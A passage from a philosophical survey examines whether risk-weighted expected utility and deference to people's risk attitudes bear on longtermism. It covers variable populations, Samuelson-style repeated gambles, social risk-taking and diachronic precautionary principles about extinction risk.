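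An egalitarian might say that the coin toss does not turn out better, because it leaves one person with nothing. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh avoid this reply with cases built on Allais's gambles. In these cases, someone must choose for two people between policies that always produce the same pattern of benefits and differ only in who gets which benefit. Both people prefer the same policy, because it gives one of them a guaranteed benefit and the other a better long shot, but an impartial observer has no reason to prefer either policy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that preferences about risk probably don't reflect a person's best interests, which removes one reason for deferring to those preferences.

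Mogensen instead thinks the ideal behind Buchak's rule is that our choices should be justifiable to each person they affect, and this ideal supports the policy that both people prefer. Pettigrew's method adds up welfare first and then applies a combined attitude to risk to the total, so following it would mean choosing the coin toss against the wishes of both Afryea and Beom-seok.

Pettigrew (2023) replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* that we must justify to people the attitude to risk we use, not the choice itself. Utilitarianism specifies the ends of action but not how to pursue them under uncertainty. He thinks the same gap arises when people with the same evidence rationally disagree about probabilities, since a utilitarian choosing for them must still use some probabilities. If Afryea and Beom-seok complain that they both wanted the other option, we can say that each was considering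 their own welfare while we were considering total welfare.

This position is coherent, but Mogensen doubts that it shows much respect for the people concerned. In the case based on Allais's gambles, the two policies are equal in total welfare under every risk function. Someone who picks the policy that both people disliked cannot defend the choice by appealing to those people's attitude to risk, since any other attitude would also have permitted it. Mogensen adds that if several attitudes are equally good ways of pursuing the good, a pure consequentialist has no reason to use other people's attitudes rather than any other. Pettigrew aims his argument at consequentialist longtermists, who can therefore reject this premise without giving up anything they believe. This does not answer his argument about donors who are themselves risk averse.

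### People who may never exist

Respecting each person's attitude to risk becomes even harder when our choice affects who will exist. To apply Afryea's attitude to her prospects, we need to know how well off she would be in every outcome. Mogensen argues that in an outcome where she never exists, she has no level of welfare, not even zero. Her risk-weighted expected welfare is then undefined, and so is any total that includes it. Expected total welfare doesn't have this problem, because we can add up the welfare of whoever exists in each outcome and then average those totals, weighted by probability.

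Mogensen considers three repairs. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but this would make respect for attitudes to risk almost irrelevant to the long-term future. We could give non-existence a welfare of zero, as some philosophers do, but he finds this as incredible as saying that logic has a temperature. Or we could assume that a particular population exists, assess each person's prospects on that assumption, add them up, and then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population will exist.

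The last of these fails in an example that Mogensen credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. The three states are equally likely, a dash means that the person never exists, and everyone again has r(p) = p².

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba under option G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba under option H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only by adding a person with a life worth living in state 3, yet H scores 4.56 and G scores 6.67. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the method groups those states together and discounts each person's uncertain welfare within the group. Under G, the populations in those states differ, so no such discount applies. Mogensen cites Thoma and Weisberg for the underlying problem, which is that REU can give the same option different values depending on how one groups its outcomes.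 He concludes that no known way of combining people's prospects both respects their attitudes to risk in ordinary cases and gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a related objection based on the non-identity problem, Derek Parfit's observation that many of our choices affect which people will exist. Suppose you can have a child in your twenties, or wait and have a different child in your thirties, when your life will be more settled. The earlier child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up risk averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to like risk. If you should defer to the attitude of the child you have, then either choice is wrong, because the earlier child's attitude implies that you should have waited, and the later child's implies that you should have gambled on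 the earlier child.

We might try to solve this by judging each option according to the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply with an example in which a child could be raised in a city or a suburb. The child has the same even chance of a happy or an unhappy life in either place, but either kind of life would be slightly better in the suburb. The child would grow up to be risk averse in the suburb and to like risk in the city. Since the gamble looks better to someone who likes risk, the proposal favours the city, even though the child would be slightly worse off there however things turned out.

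Pettigrew anticipates part of this difficulty and says that we should avoid a risky option at least when we would avoid it for every population that might exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition is unlikely to hold, and that the puzzles return if the possible populations are risk averse to different degrees. Their remaining objection, that even a risk-averse donor need not hasten extinction, does not depend on whose attitude to risk counts.

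### Thoma on health spending, and an inference about future people

Thoma supports deference more firmly in health policy. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, Thoma (2025) considers a treatment that gives each patient 2 quality-adjusted life-years for certain and another that gives an even chance of 5 or nothing. The standard method favours the gamble because its expected value is 2.5, even if every patient would refuse it. Cher and colleagues found in 1997 that surgery for an enlarged prostate gave an otherwise healthy 70-year-old man more expected life-years than watchful waiting, but that watchful waiting was the better option once they assumed mild to moderate risk aversion.

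Thoma rejects four defences of the standard method. One is that risk aversion is irrational and policy-makers should correct it. She replies that the axioms of expected utility theory don't require people to be risk-neutral about value. She finds arguments about long series of choices stronger, but doubts that they apply to treatments people face once or twice in their lives.

Another defence is that individual risks cancel out. Among 10,000 patients, the gamble would yield about 25,000 life-years, with almost no chance of yielding less than the 20,000 from the safe treatment. But each patient would still face an even chance of getting nothing. Thoma argues that to ignore this, we would have to treat health as valuable apart from the people who have it, as if they were mere vessels for it.

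Thoma also denies that analysts can leave risk for others to deal with later, since nobody else has the information to do so. The remaining defence is that policy-makers need not defer to people's attitudes to risk at all. She grants that this is more promising if these attitudes are only ways of pursuing one's ends. But policy-makers would still need a reason to choose risk neutrality over other permissible attitudes, and she finds none, so deference is at least a non-arbitrary default. She recommends that analysts either build patients' attitudes into their calculations or report the risks individuals face alongside the usual results, so that policy-makers can leave more choices to doctors and patients.

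Thoma does not apply this argument to people who do not yet exist, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Her challenge to risk neutrality seems to apply to them too, though. She remarks in a note that it is also unclear why policy-makers should be risk neutral about uncertainty that affects a whole population at once, such as whether a treatment works in general. Longtermists who maximise expected value need a similar justification for risk neutrality, and calling it a neutral compromise is not enough.

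Her case for deference applies much less well to future people. We cannot ask them about risk, though surveys of people alive today might support a guess. More fundamentally, her argument relies on patients who will exist whichever treatment the policy-maker funds, and who bear the risk themselves. Most of the value that longtermists see in preventing extinction lies in the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. People who never exist bear no risk, and if their absence is a loss, it is not a loss to them. Thoma's reasons therefore cast doubt on using expected value for the far future, but they do not show that we should be risk averse instead.

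Deference makes most sense for people who are already alive. A catastrophe that ended humanity this century would kill many of them early, and a cautious person has strong reason to want protection from that. Deferring to them would therefore tend to support work to prevent such catastrophes, contrary to Pettigrew's conclusion. But the justification would be the interests of the present generation, and it would support far less spending than the longtermist's estimates of future lives would.

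## Whether risk aversion matters over a long series of decisions

The choices described so far are single decisions, but people and governments take risks constantly. Caution that seems sensible in one choice can mean giving up a lot over a hundred. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma uses this fact against REU, the theory behind Pettigrew's case. She argues that REU either recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility theory or fails to describe a steady attitude to risk.

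### One gamble and a hundred

Thoma begins with a lunchtime conversation that the economist Paul Samuelson reported in 1963. Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets because he would then be almost certain to come out ahead. Samuelson showed that these answers, though both seem sensible, conflict with expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse the single bet however much he had already won or lost. The theory can explain the refusal only if extra dollars quickly lose their usefulness to him, but then the large winnings from a hundred bets would be worth very little to him.

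REU allows both answers. Suppose the sums are units of value, the gambles are independent, and r(p) = p². A single gamble then scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, which is worse than the 0 for refusing.

| Number of gambles | Expected value | REU | REU per gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | −12.5 | −6.3 |
| 3 | 150 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 500 | 236 | 23.6 |
| 100 | 5,000 | about 4,150 | 41.5 |
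| 1,000 | 50,000 | about 47,300 | 47.3 |

With this risk function, an option's REU is the result you would expect from the worse of two independent tries at it. A single gamble often goes badly in at least one of two tries, but a series of a hundred almost never does, because wins and losses largely offset each other. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of gambles, while the spread of total results grows only with its square root. REU per gamble therefore approaches the expected value of 50 as the series gets longer.

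### Why escaping the long run weakens REU

Suppose the colleague faces one gamble a day for a hundred days. If he is a resolute chooser, he picks the best plan for the whole period at the start and sticks to it, so he accepts every gamble. A sophisticated chooser predicts his own later choices and works backwards. He knows he will refuse on the last day, when only one gamble remains. That makes the day before effectively the last, so he will refuse then too, and so on back to the first day. He ends up with nothing, though at the start he would have paid about 4,150 to bind himself to accept every gamble. Critics of expected utility theory often defend resolute choice because it avoids this result. Thoma adds that if nobody knows which gamble will be the last, the backward reasoning has no starting point, and a sophisticated chooser may accept as well.

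To decide how much of the future the plan should cover, Thoma appeals to a common view among decision theorists that it is rational to consider only part of one's situation if one has good reason to think the full picture would lead to the same choice. For a resolute follower of REU, the full picture often leads to a different choice, because the risk function applies to all their gambles together, even unrelated ones. Thoma gives the example of a commuter who can cycle, which always takes the same time, or catch a train that may be early or late. If the values match those in Samuelson's bet, a commuter who plans two days at a time will cycle, but one who plans three days at a time will take the train. The full picture covers a lifetime of risky choices, and Thoma argues that a resolute follower of REU who considers all of them will treat small gambles approximately as expected utility theory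 recommends.

A defender of REU could let people decide how far ahead to look, or drop the requirement that they stick to a plan. But then the same risk function is compatible with accepting every gamble, refusing every gamble, or anything in between. A very cautious person who considers a bet as part of their whole life may accept it, while a more daring person who considers it alone refuses. Buchak intended the risk function to describe a lasting trait, somewhere between prudence and venturesomeness. Thoma objects that the function would no longer explain what people choose or help them decide. It would also be harder to defer to someone else's attitude to risk, since a doctor who knew a patient's risk function would still need to know how far ahead the patient looks.

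Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, raise a related problem about single choices. Even the certain $1 million in Allais's example leaves the rest of one's life uncertain, since illness or a lawsuit could cancel its benefits. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives. They set the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million at 0, 1 and 2, and the standard deviation of each curve at 0.2. With r(p) = p², the million now scores 0.887 and the riskier alternative 0.900, so REU no longer yields the preference for the million that was supposed to support it. Making the agent more risk averse doesn't help, because the other half of Allais's pattern reverses before that preference returns.

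Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely, so the curves should be lopsided. She shows that REU then recovers the usual preferences with some plausible figures. She also says that people treat Allais's gambles as a thought experiment and take the prizes at face value. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find technical and philosophical problems in both replies. The dispute matters less for the examples about extinction, because their outcomes are already whole futures for humanity and nobody mistakes any of them for a certainty.

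### Rare decisions with high stakes

Thoma proposes her conclusion for small-stakes gambles and describes its extension to long series of different gambles as speculation. Wilkinson proves a version of that extension in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* If two options differ in expected value and enough other risky decisions follow, REU ranks the two options as expected value does, provided the risk function has no sudden jumps.

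Wilkinson nevertheless thinks that risk aversion matters, because it can take a very large number of later gambles to make REU agree with expected value. However many later gambles a person will face, some decision has stakes high enough for the two theories to disagree about it. He mentions Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's to develop new kinds of wheat. Theories of moral choice that agree about everyday matters but disagree about decisions like these still differ in the cases that matter most.

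Gambles with long odds also average out very slowly. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101. By the REU formula with r(p) = p², it takes roughly 320,000 repetitions for the gamble to come out ahead. Wilkinson mistakenly says eleven are enough, but eleven gambles score only about 1.1, while eleven certain cures score 11. The correct figure supports his conclusion better. No individual donor makes 320,000 gifts, and longtermist projects usually have far longer odds than 1 in 100.

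### Stefánsson's case for taking social risks

Thoma's argument is about one person's life. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, extends the reasoning to governments. He uses "longtermism" loosely, for the view that a planner should take the long-term perspective, and thinks that the stronger view held by Greaves and MacAskill implies this weaker one. He argues that a planner who foresees many later risks should accept some policies that would seem too risky on their own.

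One version of his argument treats policies as a bundle, like the hundred bets. This version works only if the planner can commit to the whole series, since otherwise each government may refuse its own gamble. Stefánsson points out that societies do bind themselves, for example by passing laws that stop politicians from setting interest rates.

His other version needs no such commitment. Suppose a planner expects society's total wellbeing to be about 100 units but thinks it could be anywhere from −5 to 205. On Stefánsson's figures, that future has an REU of 62.03. Adding a gamble with an even chance of losing 1 unit or gaining 2 raises the REU to 62.27, so the planner should accept it. If the planner were certain that the total would be 100, the same gamble would lower the REU from 100 to 99.75. A small risk adds little to the uncertainty of an already uncertain future, so its positive expected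 value can be enough to make it worth accepting.

One of Stefánsson's conditions for these arguments is that the gambles in a bundle are largely independent. If three of Samuelson's gambles all succeed or fail together, they score −75, much worse than one alone. Lifting pandemic restrictions in preschools and lifting them in high schools are linked in this way, because the same facts about the virus determine both results. Changing the top tax rate and legalising drugs are probably independent enough.

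People must also be able to stop a policy that turns out badly. Sweden opened publicly funded education to private providers in the 1990s. According to Stefánsson, most experts now consider the results harmful, but the providers have become a wealthy lobby and attempts to cap their dividends have mostly failed. If each generation passes a mistake on to the next, the total loss may be very large, even if the mistake looked small at first.

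Finally, the gamble must not risk catastrophe. Stefánsson imagines a planner offered an even chance of gaining 2 units or never being able to gamble again. A planner who looks only two gambles ahead may accept, because two of the standard gambles are not worth taking. A planner who looks a hundred gambles ahead will refuse, because losing would mean giving up a valuable series. So taking the long view makes a planner more willing to accept ordinary social risks but more averse to the risk of extinction, at least if the future looks good.

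### Applying the argument to extinction

Thoma does not apply her argument to extinction, and there is good reason to think it does not carry over. The hundred bets are attractive because later wins make up for earlier losses. Humanity can go extinct only once, and no later gains could make up for it.

Suppose humanity faces a 1% chance of disaster in each of the next hundred centuries, and each century without disaster is worth 100 units. In one version of this model, a disaster eliminates only the value of the century in which it occurs, while in the other it also eliminates the value of every later century.

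| | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs one century | 9,900 | about 9,850 |
| Disaster ends the series | 6,276 | 4,265 |

REU is within 1% of the expected value when humanity can recover, but about a third lower when it can't. In a series of a thousand centuries without recovery, REU is half the expected value. Risk aversion therefore matters more over a longer series when humanity can't recover, whereas with Samuelson's bets it matters less.

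Risk aversion still matters when many people work to prevent extinction. Suppose a thousand projects each raise the chance of survival by one in a million, so that together they raise it from 0.5 to 0.501. Their success all depends on whether humanity survives, so a risk-averse planner still faces a single gamble with everything at stake, rather than a thousand independent ones. The background argument fails too, because it applies to risks that are small compared with the planner's other uncertainties, and the risk of extinction is a large part of a longtermist's uncertainty.

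A donor who is risk averse about their own impact can gain a little by planning ahead. In the earlier choice between saving 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹², one gift to the risky project scored 1. Forty such gifts make the chance forty times as large, so with r(p) = p² they score 1,600, while forty safe gifts score 40,000. The donor would have to plan more than 1,000 gifts before the risky project came out ahead, which a large foundation might do but most people could not.

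So risk aversion still matters, but this doesn't settle whether it favours preventing extinction. In the model where disaster ends the series, removing the risk for the first century adds 63 units of expected value but 87 units of REU. A risk-averse planner would therefore give up more in certain benefits to remove that risk than a risk-neutral one would, as Greaves and MacAskill would predict. But the model treats extinction as the worst possible outcome. A long miserable future would also happen only once, so longtermists can't reject Pettigrew's argument just by pointing out that risks average out.

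### Precaution and risks that build up

Disasters can also come from many small steps, and precautionary principles are supposed to guard against them. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* quotes a much-cited version from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, such principles appeal partly because governments have often ignored early warnings.

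In *Time for caution*, Thoma argues that these principles may not prevent such delay. Suppose a government must take precautions against any activity with at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and some activity has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year. The yearly risk is below the threshold, so a government that considers one year at a time will never act. Over fifty years, the chance of a catastrophe is nearly 5%.

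Thoma's remedy is to make the principle diachronic, so that it governs a series of decisions over time instead of each one separately. In the example, the government would have to add up the risk from the whole series and stop after ten years, just before the total reached 1%. The principle would then have to specify which risks to add together and over what period, which the usual formulations don't do.

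But Thoma thinks diachronic principles create their own temptations to delay. Real thresholds are vague, so it is never clear that one more year would cross them. Governments also tend to ignore past risks. After ten years without a catastrophe, an official can say that the earlier risk no longer matters and that another year adds only 0.1%. If every official reasons this way, the government never stops taking the risk.

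Thoma's argument has an obvious application to longtermism. If, for illustration, people accepted a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction each century, the chance of extinction would be about 10% within a hundred centuries, and extinction would be almost certain within a million years. To keep the total risk over a million years below 1%, they could accept a risk of no more than about one in a million each century. A generation that considered only its own share could easily think a risk a thousand times higher was acceptable.

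A diachronic principle would rule that out, but it would be harder to follow across generations than within one government. People born after a risk has passed have even more reason to treat it as finished, since they never chose to take it. They may also ask why they should accept stricter limits because their ancestors were reckless. Laws and constitutions can bind later generations to some extent, but those generations can repeal them. Longtermists who want humanity to limit its total risk therefore need institutions that track it, and a reason for each new generation to maintain those institutions.
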